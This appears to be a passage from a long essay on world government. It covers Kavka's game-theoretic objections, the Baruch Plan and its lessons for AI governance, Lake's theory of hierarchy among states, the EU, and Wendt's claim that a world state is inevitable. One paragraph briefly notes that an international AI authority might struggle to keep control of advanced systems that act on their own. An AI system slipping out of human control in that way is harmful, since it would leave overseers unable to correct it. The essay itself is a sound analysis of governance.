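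Kavka's second reply is that a common power might benefit every state and still be irrational for each state to join first. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear power assigns a value of 10 to a world in which all nuclear powers join, 6 to staying armed under anarchy, and 0 to disarming and joining while another power stays out. It should then join only if it thinks the chance that all the others will join is above 60%. There are nine nuclear-armed states today, so if the other eight decide independently, each must be about 94% likely to join. This is the stag hunt again, with more players and a much worse result for those who cooperate when others don't.

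The two replies reinforce each other. If deterrence worked badly and anarchy were worth 2, each of the other eight states would need to be only about 82% likely to join. The better deterrence works, the more certain a state has to be that the others will join before it gives up its weapons.

A treaty that takes effect only when every country has ratified it would answer Kavka on the problem of signing, since no country would have to join first. But countries would still have to dismantle their weapons and open their plants in some order, so they would face the dispute of 1946 again.

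Reinhold Niebuhr raised a different objection in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). He thought that people obey a government mainly because they already belong to a community. Police and courts can deal with a few lawbreakers, but they cannot hold together a population that does not want to live under the same laws. The American states, for example, had fought a war together before they wrote their constitution. Niebuhr knew of no peoples who had formed a community because they feared one another, though many had done so because they feared a common enemy. If he was right, the danger of nuclear war gives states a reason to want a world government but does not create the community that such a government would need to work.

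*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* partly answers this objection by noting that warring groups with different cultures have been merging into larger states for most of history. But many of those mergers were conquests, and Niebuhr admitted that a tyrant could impose a government on people who shared nothing else. His objection is also much stronger against Hutchins's world constitution than against an Atomic Development Authority, which would have needed people to tolerate its inspectors but not to think of themselves as one nation. Around 1960 Niebuhr himself concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, though he still had no idea how to bring one about.

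### A Baruch Plan for AI

Several recent writers have looked to the Baruch Plan of 1946 for lessons about AI. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial enforcement aimed at particular dangers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with far weaker powers than Baruch had wanted, is an example of partial enforcement. *Cold War to Code War*, by the AI-limits campaign group ControlAI, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and recommends designing agreements that make giving it up politically easier.

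Both lessons are plausible, but one negotiation between Truman's government and Stalin's is weak evidence for either. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into a single outcome and look instead at how officials behaved along the way. They find that a radical scheme can become official policy within months, and that its supporters can abandon it just as quickly. They also find that secrecy did a lot of damage. Groves's forecast depended partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so most of the people who relied on it could not check it.

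AI differs from the atomic energy of 1946 in several ways that limit the comparison. In 1946 governments owned the atomic industry and few people depended on it, so an international authority could have taken it over without much disruption. Private companies lead the development of AI, and businesses worldwide already use it. The danger from AI is also harder to see. Everyone at the UN knew what had happened to Hiroshima, whereas governments may have to decide about superintelligence before it has harmed anyone.

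Baruch's Authority would be a riskier institution if it worked on AI. He wanted it to lead the world in atomic research, including research on explosives, so that it could recognize cheating. An AI authority with the same mandate would have to build the world's most capable systems and keep control of them. This could be harder than guarding bombs, because an advanced AI system might act by itself. Even if the authority kept control, whoever ran it might have the decisive strategic advantage that the plan was supposed to prevent anyone from gaining.

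Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which affects Kavka's first reply. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so a weaker rival can become reasonably safe without catching up. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power. If there is none, a country that was behind could not make itself safe without catching up, and deterrence might no longer make anarchy bearable.

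## American alliances and the European Union as partial hierarchies

The Atomic Development Authority would have governed states in only one matter. It was never created, but other forms of limited authority over states developed in the decade after the war. An American general commanded NATO's forces in Europe, American troops stayed on in West Germany and Japan, and most of Western Europe fixed its currencies to the dollar. Six European countries also set up institutions that could make law for all of them. "Anarchy" does not describe these arrangements well, although they did not amount to a world government.

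The political scientist David Lake argues in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) that states often have authority over one another, to varying degrees. He accepts that no authority stands above the world as a whole, but he pointed out in *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007) that it is a fallacy to infer from this that every pair of states must be in anarchy.

### Authority as a bargain

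Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, uses the idea of a social contract to explain how one state can have authority over another. The dominant state supplies order, which means protection from violence, reasonably secure property and some assurance that others will keep their promises. In return, subordinate states comply with the commands needed to maintain that order. If the exchange lasts, both sides come to think that the dominant state has a right to command in certain matters and to punish disobedience. Most scholars of international relations had assumed that authority comes from law. A governor of California, for example, has powers because a constitution gives them to whoever wins the election. No law of this kind stands above states, so on this view no state can have authority over another.

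Lake's subordinate states trade obedience for protection, as Hobbes's subjects do, but they give up control of only a few matters, while Hobbes's subjects give up the right to govern themselves all at once. A country might accept that the United States can forbid it to ally with a rival but not order it into a war. The hierarchy grows if the country later accepts such orders too.

Anarchy and complete hierarchy are therefore the two ends of a scale, and Lake uses one such scale for security and another for economics. Ordinary diplomacy is at the anarchic end of the security scale. In a sphere of influence, the dominant state forbids alliances with other great powers, and in a protectorate it controls most of the subordinate's security policy. The economic scale runs from free market exchange to dependency. A country near the hierarchical end of both scales belongs to an empire. A world state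 would need the strongest kind of authority over every country's use of force.

Lake also explains why a dominant state that has one subordinate tends to look for more. American control of West Germany after 1945 made France safer as well, whether or not France gave anything in return. The United States dealt with this by extending its protection to the whole region through NATO, in exchange for bases, influence over its allies' defence policies and their promise to arm themselves too. Protecting each extra country cost fairly little because the ships, aircraft and bases already existed. Having many subordinates also made enforcement easier. When Cuba left the American sphere, the Organization of American States voted for sanctions against it, so the United States was not acting alone. But distance and complexity eventually push the costs up again, and a base in Central America is no use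 in Korea, so hierarchies tend to cluster in regions.

### Four measures of American authority

Lake measured the authority of one dominant state, the United States, from 1950 to 2000. He used two indicators for security and two for economics.

| Indicator | How Lake calculates it | Highest score in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | American military personnel in the country, divided by its population | Panama |
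| Independent alliances | 1 ÷ (1 + the number of allies it does not share with the United States); zero if it has no alliance with the United States | Nearly all of the Americas and Western Europe |
| Currency | Four steps, from a floating currency to adopting the dollar | Eleven countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
| Trade dependence | Trade with the United States as a share of GDP, minus the shares for the other permanent members of the UN Security Council; never below zero | Canada |

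He rescales each indicator so that its highest value in 1995 equals 1, then adds the two in each pair and rescales the total in the same way. By these measures, Panama was the country most subordinate to the United States in security in 1995, and Canada was the most subordinate in economics.

American troops give the United States influence over their host because they can draw it into a war, as happened to Saudi Arabia in 1991, or hold it back. American soldiers near the border in South Korea deterred the North and, in the early Cold War, also restrained the South from provoking it. The alliance indicator is meant to measure a country's lack of alternatives to the United States. A country allied only with the United States and other American allies scores 1, while a country with three allies outside that group scores 0.25. The indicator leaves out informal arrangements, so Israel, Saudi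 Arabia and Kuwait all get zero. It also gives a country with no American soldiers about half of the top security score if the country has a treaty with the United States and no outside allies.

Lake's main finding is that subordinate countries spend a smaller share of their income on defence. *Rules and Enforcement*, an online course text, repeats the test with Lake's data and a different statistical model. It estimates that a country with Panama's 1995 security score spends about 77% less on defence than a similar country with a score of zero, for example about 0.9% of GDP instead of 4%. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Economic hierarchy made no detectable difference to defence spending.

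The course text also looks at which countries started militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. In the model, countries with very low security scores have up to an 8% chance of starting one in a given year. The chance falls below 1% for the few countries whose scores reached two to three times Panama's 1995 score.

Lake finds that the United States was more likely to help subordinates in a crisis than to help other countries, and that subordinates were more likely to join a war once the United States was in it. Nearly all of Latin America followed it into both world wars. Most of these countries sent few soldiers or none, so their support was largely symbolic, although declaring war on Germany carried some risk.

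Regions that had come under strong American authority also tended to be more peaceful. Around 2000, the United States had authority over more countries in the Americas than anywhere else. Hardly anyone in North America expected a war between neighbours, and South American governments had rules that limited their use of force. Western Europe was as peaceful as North America, and its peace had developed under strong American authority, which had since declined. American authority was weak in South Asia and southern Africa, where governments still planned for war. Lake names one clear exception, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which developed into a security organization mainly after American forces had left Vietnam.

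This evidence does not prove that hierarchy causes peace, and Lake describes the regional pattern as a correlation. The United States may have found it easier to lead countries that already had little reason to fight one another. The averages can also hide the danger that a dominant state will keep the peace among its subordinates but go to war to stop one from leaving. In 2009, Lake credited Russian dominance with regulating conflict among the former Soviet republics. But Russia had fought Georgia the year before, and it attacked Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022, after both countries had turned towards the West.

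### Authority or coercion

American forces invaded Panama in 1989, partly from bases they already had there, and seized its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Six years later Panama had the highest security score in the world. Lake intends his indicators to measure authority that subordinates accept as legitimate, and he reasons that a country which hosts foreign troops for years without looking for other allies has probably accepted them. But it might also be afraid, or have no other ally available. Canada's score is even easier to explain, because the country shares a very long border with the world's largest economy.

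Joining the dominant state's wars is ambiguous in the same way. *America's Allies and War*, a book reviewed by E-International Relations, examines how Britain, France and Italy responded to seven American interventions. The three countries were most likely to contribute when they valued the alliance at the time, saw a threat to themselves or had prestige at stake. A government with these motives is making a calculation and need not believe it has a duty to follow.

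In *Embedded authority*, MacDonald (2017) agrees with Lake that hierarchy is a relation of authority, but thinks it depends less on formal rules than on subtle manipulation and informal practice. He quotes an admission from Lake's earlier work that voluntary hierarchies may be almost too burdensome for dominant states, which leaves "coercion by technologically superior polities" to explain some cases.

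The consent looks narrower in Lake's later work. *Indirect Rule* describes the United States as ruling through a friendly group inside the subordinate country. The group adopts the policies Washington prefers and gets American support in return. Fordham notes in a review that this makes the group's domestic opponents worse off and gives them a reason to resent the United States. In Lake's original theory, a country's citizens grant authority to a foreign state. If only one faction consents, the bargain may be coercive for everyone else.

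How the United States responds when a country withdraws its consent is a better test of American authority than whether the country hosts American troops. In 1966 France left NATO's military command and told American forces to leave its territory, and they left. In 1991 the Philippine senate rejected a new treaty on American bases, and the United States gave them up. By contrast, the United States imposed an embargo on Cuba and trained the exiles who invaded it. These cases suggest that American authority rested largely on consent in Western Europe but much less so in the Caribbean, although both regions scored high on the alliance indicator.

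### When the leader stops restraining itself

In Lake's theory the dominant state has obligations too, and its subordinates should withdraw their consent if it stops protecting them or uses its position against them. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, acknowledged in a January 2026 speech that American restraint had always been incomplete. He said that the strongest powers had exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them, but that American dominance had also helped to provide public goods such as open sea lanes (quoted in *Don't Give Up on Global Order*, 2026).

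The second Trump administration has used American power over allies much more openly. From early 2025, it put tariffs on both allies and rivals, as Brookings' *Whose rules* describes. *The Postwar Liberal International Order in Transition* recounts how the administration used tariffs on Canada and Mexico to get concessions on drugs and migration. Trade dependence, which Lake read as a sign that Canada tacitly accepted American authority, also made these tariffs hurt.

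Security commitments have also become less certain. When reporters asked Trump about military action against Greenland, a Danish territory, he replied that the United States needed Greenland for defence, according to the Lowy Institute's *Trump has swapped productive hypocrisy for crude exercises of power*. NATO members promise to defend one another, but no authority above the United States could stop it from attacking one of them. In 2026 Trump also cut back military exercises with South Korea, citing his good relationship with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un. The Irish Times' *The wheels are coming off the US world order* (2026) warns that although the exercises never caused a war, abandoning South Korea could.

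An invented example shows how a hierarchy could outlast this behaviour. Suppose a country values protection at 10 units and puts the burden of complying with the protector's demands at 4. If it can leave freely, it should stay as long as it thinks the protector is more than 40% likely to keep its word. If the demands grow and the burden rises to 7, that threshold rises to 70%. But if the protector can also punish it for leaving, and the punishment would do 5 units of harm, the threshold falls to 20%. Threats can therefore sustain a hierarchy despite broken promises, in the sense that subordinates still comply, but they no longer do so because they think the dominant state has a right to command.

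It is hard to tell from the outside which of these is happening. In June 2025, NATO's members agreed to raise their spending on defence and related items to 5% of GDP by 2035. Lake's theory predicts that countries will arm themselves when they lose confidence in their protector, so the increase looks like a sign that the hierarchy is weakening. But Trump had demanded it, so it also looks like obedience. Refusals are easier to interpret. France and Germany refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the Free Press' *Trump Doctrine* reports that European allies refused to join the American and Israeli war against Iran in early 2026. In *Future of World Order*, Nye (2025) thought we might not know until 2029 whether this was a lasting decline or another temporary disruption.

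### Shared authority in the European Union

Unlike American allies, members of the European Union (EU) vote on the rules they have to follow. In many areas, a law can pass if 55% of the member states support it and they contain at least 65% of the EU's population. A government that loses the vote still has to obey. No single state is in command, so the members restrain one another, somewhat as the American states did in what Deudney calls a negarchy.

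The EU has no army or police force to make a member obey, and relies mostly on the members' own judges. National courts apply European law and put it ahead of national law where the two conflict, so a government that wants to break European law usually has to defy courts in its own country. If those courts fail to stop it, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can sue the government in the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. In 2021 the court told Poland to suspend a disciplinary system for judges, and fined it a million euros a day when it did not. Poland did not pay the fine, so the Commission deducted the money from funds it owed Poland.

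This method works less well when a government cares more about the issue than about the money, or when the offence is over before the court acts. In 2015 a majority of governments voted to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among the members, with Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic opposed. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in court and lost, but Hungary still took nobody. The scheme had expired by the time the court ruled in 2020 that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken the law.

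Members can also leave the EU. Britain did so in 2020 after long and bitter negotiations, but nobody raised an army to stop it, as Lincoln did against the seceding Southern states in 1861. Letting members leave removes the main cause of a civil war over secession. The EU can allow this because a country that leaves a market mostly harms itself. The same right would be a much more serious weakness in an authority that controlled nuclear weapons or dangerous AI, because a member that left could then threaten all the others.

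EU decisions on foreign policy and defence still require unanimity, and each government decides whether to send its own soldiers to war. Lake doubts that the EU achieved its peace entirely by itself. The United States protected Western Europe from the Soviet Union and prevented conflict between Germany and its neighbours before the common institutions had much power. The EU then took over much of the economic authority that the United States lost when fixed exchange rates ended in the 1970s. European integration therefore shows that states which already feel safe can share authority over trade and law, but not that they could have made themselves safe by doing so. If American protection becomes unreliable, Europeans will have to find out whether the EU can protect them instead.

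### Chips and models in exchange for compliance

American governments have begun to offer access to AI in exchange for cooperation. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none. Everyone else faced limits, which a government could raise by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but its AI Action Plan that July proposed exporting American chips, models and software to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. The plan also recommended tariffs and other penalties for allies that sold rivals the technology the United States was withholding.

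The United Arab Emirates made a bargain of this kind in May 2025. It wanted large numbers of advanced chips, and in return it agreed to align its national security regulations with American ones and to help finance data centres in the United States. It partly resembles Lake's subordinates, because it accepted some American control over whom it could share technology with. But a buyer who accepts conditions on a sale has not agreed that the seller has a right to give orders. The arrangement would count as authority in Lake's sense only if it lasted and the Emirates regarded later American demands as binding even when it had no new chips to gain.

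AI could support larger hierarchies than military bases do, because it would weaken the limits that kept earlier hierarchies regional. Training an advanced model is very expensive, but the developer can then offer it to another country for little more than the cost of the computing power needed to run it. Distance also hardly matters, since the same model can help defend computer networks in both Panama and South Korea, whereas a base in Panama cannot defend South Korea.

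The bargain could also be worse for the subordinates. American troops are stationed in South Korea so that an attack on the country would hit them too, which makes the American promise to defend it more believable. A country that rents access to a model over the internet has no such assurance, and its supplier could cut it off within minutes. Having its own copy of the model would make it safer, but the supplier would then lose its leverage. If protection against other countries' AI became very valuable, subordinates might tolerate much worse treatment. In the earlier example, if the value of protection rises from 10 to 30, a country that is free to leave should accept the harsher terms even from a protector that is only 24% likely to keep its word.

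Competition between suppliers gives subordinate states some defence against this. Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can download, so a country that finds American terms too harsh can run those instead if it has the chips. Lake's alliance indicator could be adapted to count such alternatives. A leader able to dominate everyone could ignore them and would no longer need to bargain.

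### What partial hierarchy lacks

A hierarchy can grow by covering more matters or more states, but whether it becomes a world government depends mainly on how many states it covers. An institution that could make binding rules for every country, but only about AI, would be a world government with a very narrow remit, while an empire that controlled every detail of life in half the world would not be a world government. Today's hierarchies therefore fall short mainly because the strongest states are not subordinate to anybody.

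Some American writers have suggested extending American leadership to the whole world. They argue that this would be easier to establish than an international authority, and some add that American institutions are better. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* objects that the war in Iraq provoked resistance there and made American allies doubt Washington's judgment. Even if the project succeeded, the United States would be making rules for the world without having to follow them. For American leadership to become shared government, other countries would need a say in the rules and a way to enforce them against the United States.

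Supporters of "global governance" prefer something closer to the European route, in which states gradually give more power to bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* quotes Alexander Wendt's objection that the key problem is "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers". Fines and lost subsidies might change Poland's behaviour, but they would not stop a nuclear-armed state that had decided on war. A global version of the EU would need either its own armed force or members willing to fight on its behalf, and negotiations over the Baruch Plan stalled on this issue. It also could not let a great power leave as easily as Britain left the EU, because that power could then arm without restraint.

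A universal hierarchy would also change the bargain. Countries under American authority have been able to get better terms because they could turn to the Soviet Union, to China or to one another. If every country belonged to the same hierarchy, none would have an outside ally, and all would get the maximum score on Lake's alliance indicator whether or not they had consented. Because they could no longer threaten to leave, they would need votes, courts and some control over force to protect themselves.

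## Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

In Lake's hierarchies, the strongest states answer to nobody. Alexander Wendt, an American political scientist, thinks that even those states will eventually come under a common authority, whether or not anyone sets out to create one. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that anarchy is unstable and that only a world state can end the instability.

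Wendt's claim is bolder than those of other theorists. Realists, who think insecurity drives states to compete, expect anarchy and war to continue. Liberals think states can live in peace if trade, democracy or international institutions spread, but they admit that nothing guarantees this. Wendt claims that every path leads to a world state, though he is much less sure when. In the published article he guesses "100–200(?) years", or between 2103 and 2203, and adds that his argument doesn't depend on the guess. In a draft from January 2003 he had said within 100 years, while Jebari and Adler give his estimate as about 200 years.

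### Explaining a process by its end

A teleological explanation accounts for something by the end that it serves or moves towards. People build a house in order to live in it, while an embryo grows into a puppy and then a dog without having any purpose. Wendt models the international system on the embryo. In his theory, states pursue their own goals, but the system as a whole can become a world state without having that as a goal.

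Most scientists have avoided such explanations since the seventeenth century, partly because they seem to let the future cause the present. Wendt agrees that the future cannot do this. He argues that the cause already exists in the structure that limits how a system's parts behave, much as genes limit how an embryo's cells develop.

Wendt uses self-organization theory, which studies how order arises when many parts follow local rules, to show how a system could move towards an end without a plan. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined an all-white neighbourhood where families differ in how many black neighbours they will accept. A few leave when the first black family arrives, a few more after the second, and so on. The neighbourhood can become entirely black even though almost no white family objected to living in a mixed one.

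The system also limits its parts from above. In Waltz's theory, anarchy eliminates states that fail to balance against powerful rivals, so the survivors are states that balance, whatever they intended. Wendt adds that existing limits never control everything. When something they miss threatens the system, the system must acquire further limits or break down, and the new limits bring problems of their own. The process stops at an arrangement that sustains itself, which scientists call an attractor. For a marble in a bowl, the attractor is the bottom, which the marble reaches from any point on the side.

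It is hard to know what end state the international system tends toward. Biologists have watched many embryos develop into adults, but there is only one international system, and it is still developing. An embryo also inherits its genes from adults that have already completed the process, while the international system has no such predecessors. Wendt acknowledges that nobody living through history can be certain how it will end. He points to the long fall in the number of independent political units, the histories of existing states and computer simulations, but concedes that none of this evidence would be decisive.

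### What a world state would need

Wendt deliberately chooses a demanding definition of the state, based mainly on the work of the German sociologist Max Weber. It has four parts:

1. **Common power.** The people who control organized force cannot decide independently of one another how to use it.
2. **Legitimacy.** Those who live under this power think it is right that it exists and operates as it does.
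3. **Sovereignty.** The state alone has the right to enforce the law. Following the jurist Carl Schmitt, Wendt includes the right to decide who does not belong to the community and may therefore be killed.
4. **Agency.** The members think of themselves as a "we" and can act together as one body.

The world would have to change in three ways to meet this definition. First, states would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats and expect to settle their disputes peacefully. Second, they would have to treat an attack on any of them as an attack on all. Third, they would have to accept a procedure for making binding decisions about the use of their combined force, and so give up the right to decide individually whether to go to war.

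In Wendt's world state, countries could keep their own economies, cultures and local politics. It would not need a single ruler, or even a single army, since it could ask national armies to carry out its decisions, roughly as NATO does. Wendt thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole planet, would qualify.

Wendt's world state could rely on national armies only if something reliably stopped governments from taking them back, and he leaves open what that would be. Armies that can change sides fail the first part of his definition. When eleven American states left the union in 1860 and 1861, for example, they took their militias with them.

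### The struggle for recognition

Part of Wendt's case is that nuclear weapons have left states unable to protect their people. He adds that anarchy itself produces such weapons, because a state that gets ahead in military technology forces its rivals to copy it or risk defeat. But he accepts both of Kavka's replies, that deterrence can make anarchy bearable and that a common power may be too risky for anyone to join first. Even if people did submit to one, its first soldiers and police would be armed strangers to each other, with nobody above them to keep the peace. Wendt concludes that fear alone cannot get states out of anarchy, so something must also change who they think they are.

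Wendt draws on the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's idea that people want recognition. They want others to treat them as subjects with rights and to feel obliged to give reasons for harming them. Slaves lack this recognition, as do enemies in Hobbes's state of nature. Wendt thinks people want recognition as much as they want safety, since they often risk their lives for it. They also need it to have a particular identity, just as nobody can be a teacher without students.

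"Thin" recognition is equal standing under the law. "Thick" recognition is respect for what makes a person or group special, such as virtue, success or being a great power. People will never stop competing for thick recognition, but a world state only requires that they compete without violence.

Groups also want recognition, because outsiders who do not recognize a group will not respect its members either. Wendt argues that when two groups recognize each other, they begin to form a larger "we". European states that accepted one another's sovereignty in 1648 gained rights as separate states, but held those rights only as members of a society of states, which they were willing to defend against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire.

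Everyone would prefer to receive recognition without having to give it. Wendt has two reasons for thinking that unequal recognition cannot last. First, people who lack recognition obey half-heartedly, so their rulers have to rely on coercion, which is less efficient than consent. The second reason comes from Hegel's discussion of a master and a slave. The master wants the slave to acknowledge him, but he cannot value acknowledgement from someone he considers worthless. To get recognition that he values, he has to free the slave and treat him as an equal.

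The argument about cost is the stronger of the two. Slaveholders in the American South cared a great deal about honour, but they sought it mainly from one another. A ruling group can get the recognition it wants from its own members if it has enough of them. Wendt concedes that very unequal societies have lasted a long time and that their victims sometimes considered them legitimate. He replies that people have an objective interest in recognition even when they don't feel it, and will struggle for it once something makes them want it. This protects the theory from counterexamples but makes it harder to test, because a quiet population might be content, afraid or yet to feel the desire.

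### Five stages

Wendt describes five stages, each solving a problem the previous one could not. They are logical steps more than historical periods. The world could skip some stages or slip backwards, though he thinks it would eventually more than recover from any setback.

In the first stage, states recognize no rights in one another and regard one another as enemies. If one state is much stronger, it conquers its neighbour. If the two are equally strong, they exhaust themselves fighting and preparing to fight until they agree to accept each other's existence. Better weapons make the contest more expensive, so the states reach this agreement sooner. Wendt offers this as a stylized account of the 1648 Peace of Westphalia.

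The result is a society of states, in which governments respect one another's sovereignty but not the lives of one another's citizens. They no longer try to abolish other states, but they still fight limited wars over territory and other gains. These wars become more destructive as weapons improve. Citizens also have less reason to fight, because their country's existence is no longer at stake, and they press their leaders to avoid war. This argument resembles the theory that democracies do not fight one another, but Wendt is not sure that the states need to be democracies. The Second World War was a relapse into the first stage. He thinks an Axis victory would only have delayed progress toward a world state, because the conquered peoples would have broken away unless their conquerors accepted them as equals.

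At the third stage, which Wendt calls world society, states settle all their disputes peacefully. They have not promised to help one another, though, so if a revolution brought an aggressive government to power in one country, its victims might have to fight alone. Suppose countries A and B are at peace and C threatens only B. If C conquers B, A will have a hostile power on a border that used to be safe. A therefore has a reason to defend B, and B has the same reason to defend A. Wendt expects states that see this to survive more often than states that do not.

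That leads to the fourth stage, universal collective security. Its members defend one another even when they are not in danger themselves, because they have come to identify with the whole group. The arrangement is still anarchic because members take part by choice. In the fifth stage, the world state, taking part is no longer voluntary.

### From collective security to a world state

It is not obvious why anyone would leave the fourth stage, where everyone is safe and has recognition. Kant's proposal stopped there. In his draft, Wendt called the move to a world state "the most difficult step in the argument", but the published article does not include that sentence.

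Wendt sees two weaknesses in collective security. A member can lawfully leave and arm itself for aggression. More importantly for his theory, each state still has the right to decide for itself that certain foreigners no longer count and may be killed. A state may promise never to use this right, but foreigners' recognition then depends on its goodwill. Wendt argues that recognition is secure only when someone can enforce it.

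These weaknesses might explain why collective security would break down, but Wendt also needs to show that the world would then move to a world state rather than back to rivalry. He gives three reasons. People would remember what anarchy was like, as Europeans remembered two world wars, and a future regional nuclear war might leave a similar memory everywhere. States that already defended one another would find it hypocritical to refuse to make the duty binding, since their only reason to refuse would be to keep the option of changing their minds. And people whose recognition was insecure would keep demanding that someone guarantee it.

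States that identify with one another as closely as the fourth stage requires gain little from an enforcer, while states that do not will fear what it might do to them. The best answer to this dilemma is that trust can fade. Business partners who trust each other still sign contracts because they may later fall out or sell the business to strangers, and states could likewise create an enforcer while relations were good. This makes the step reasonable but not inevitable, because partners also often put off the contract until it is too late.

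Wendt admits that the great powers have the least to gain from this step. They are less vulnerable than other states, they can keep immigrants out to protect their wealth, and they can treat weaker countries more or less as they like. He thinks this will change as destructive weapons spread, and in 2003 he gave North Korea and al-Qaeda as examples of the weak threatening the strong. Smaller states might also federate into new great powers and start arms races with the old ones. Eventually it would be safer for a great power to accept common rules than to face so many dissatisfied enemies.

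North Korea has since tested nuclear weapons, and the United States has so far responded with sanctions, missile defences and occasional summits, without giving up any sovereignty. A great power that feels threatened can protect itself in many ways before it has to share authority.

### Conquest, tyranny and nationalism

Wendt allows that the world might be united by conquest. He distinguishes a "Weberian" world state, which has a monopoly of force that people accept, from a "Hegelian" one, which also treats everyone as equals. An empire could be Weberian without being Hegelian. If the conqueror later recognized its victims as full subjects, the result would be a stable world state that had skipped the middle stages. If it did not, they would eventually break away and anarchy would return.

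Wendt answers Kant's fear of a "soulless despotism" with a similar argument. A tyranny would not last, because it would not give its subjects equal recognition. A world state that did recognize everyone might still be remote from its citizens, but so are the governments of large democracies. Representative institutions and local self-government would help. He adds that anarchy is already despotic towards foreigners, since a state that kills them in a war does not have to answer to them.

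The political theorist Timothy Burns disagreed with Wendt in a public debate. Burns (2015), in *What's Wrong With a World State*, argues that people learn courage, honesty and the habits of self-government from particular national traditions. A world state would have to weaken these traditions because they divide people. He thinks better communications would not help, since they do not create a community, and that technology makes the loss of self-rule more likely. Burns also regrets that a world without enemies would offer no more occasions like the British stand against Hitler in 1940. This is a weak reason to keep the current system, since it also produces leaders like Hitler. His point about self-rule is more serious, because equal legal standing does not give a person much influence among eight billion others.

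Wendt counts nationalism as support for his theory, even though the end of the European empires greatly increased the number of states. He argues that colonized peoples were fighting for recognition, and that only peoples who have it can freely agree to join something larger. That may be true of many former colonies, but on this reading states joining together and states breaking apart both confirm the theory.

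If every self needs another to recognize it, a world state faces a problem that other states do not, because no one would be outside it. Wendt answers that its own members would recognize it, and that it could define itself against the anarchic past, much as modern Germany defines itself against the Nazi state.

Even a durable world state might fall, and Wendt considers whether history could alternate between world states and anarchy. To use invented numbers, suppose that under anarchy a world state has a 20% chance of forming per century, and that once formed it has a 5% chance per century of collapsing. In the long run, the world would spend 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, of its time under a world state. If the chance of collapse were also 20%, it would spend half its time in anarchy. A world state would be inevitable in both cases, since one would certainly form sooner or later, but in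 the second case people could not count on keeping it.

### Whether anyone has a choice

Wendt made his name as a leading constructivist. Constructivists hold that shared ideas and identities shape what states want, a view he summed up in 1992 as "anarchy is what states make of it". In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), the political scientist Vaughn Shannon objects that a constructivist cannot also call a world state inevitable. He argues that if people can choose their identities, history can move away from a world state as well as towards one, so a world state is possible but not certain. Shannon also thinks that talk of inevitability distracts from the useful question of what conditions would make a world state possible.

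Wendt had tried to answer this objection in the original article by arguing that people still decide how and when the world reaches a world state, and how much they suffer on the way. In his exchange with Shannon, he says that teleological thinking makes people aware of how their everyday actions help or hinder the eventual outcome. He says it also gives them hope and the belief that humanity can decide its own fate as individuals can. These may be good reasons to believe in a world state, but they are not evidence that one is coming. The belief that humanity can decide its own fate is especially hard to reconcile with inevitability, because people who can decide their fate can presumably decide against a world state. Wendt himself warned in 2003 that faith in the direction of history had helped to justify Nazism and Bolshevism.

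In *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, published by E-International Relations, Dillon Stone Tatum raises a different problem: the positive feedback Wendt relies on can lock in whatever happened to come first. The QWERTY keyboard was designed to slow typists down so that early typewriters would not jam, and typists still use it because everyone has already learned it. We can explain such an outcome afterwards, but we could not have predicted it, and a random shock might have changed it. Wendt can reply that shocks change the path but not the end, as a nudge changes a marble's route to the bottom of a bowl. This reply works only if no shock can change the conditions that lead to that end.

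A more recent criticism draws on the British philosopher Michael Oakeshott's distinction between people who merely live under the same rules and people who unite behind a common purpose. Those who unite behind a purpose tend to divide over what it is. The UN Security Council divided in this way in February 2022, when Russia vetoed a resolution, backed by more than 80 states, that called on it to stop attacking Ukraine and withdraw. Both sides then claimed to be defending international law for the whole world. President Putin accused the United States of inventing its own rules, and President Biden described a rules-based order as the foundation of peace. Each leader wanted a global "we" on terms that the other rejected. The struggle for recognition may therefore keep producing rival communities instead of a single one.

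In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) had cited the great powers' growing habit of asking the UN to authorize force as a sign that the world was on course for a world state. By the same reasoning, the breakdown of that habit should count against the theory, although one such episode cannot refute a claim about the next two centuries.

### A moral argument

By 2015 Wendt had decided that his original theory was incomplete. He still thought a world state was inevitable within 100 or 200 years, but he now considered the moral case for one essential to explaining why it would come. Military and economic costs and the desire for recognition could produce a world of peaceful liberal democracies, as Kant had hoped. For those democracies to then form a world state, people would have to see that their own principles required it.

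Wendt argues that liberal democracy and state sovereignty contradict each other. Liberals believe that everyone has the same basic rights, wherever they were born. Yet liberal states use immigration controls to keep foreigners from moving freely, and they reserve the right to kill them. If an American government sent soldiers against a gang in Cleveland and the soldiers killed hundreds of bystanders, those responsible would face serious consequences. Thousands of Iraqis who died after the 2003 invasion had no such protection. Supporters of democracy also believe that power should answer to the people it affects, but American decisions affect Canadians and Iraqis who cannot vote in American elections.

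A people's right to govern itself does not by itself justify its borders, because a people cannot vote on who belongs to it without already knowing who may take part. Most borders are the result of war, language or accident. Wendt concludes that only a decision by everyone on Earth could justify dividing the world into separate peoples.

This is a powerful criticism of how states treat foreigners, but it may not require a world state. Courts with authority over wartime killing, or Deudney's shared control of weapons, might address much of it. The moral argument also makes the prediction more fragile, because it works only on people who are already liberal democrats, and only if they act on their principles. The United States professed equality while allowing slavery for generations, and it took a war to end slavery.

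### Theories of world government and human extinction

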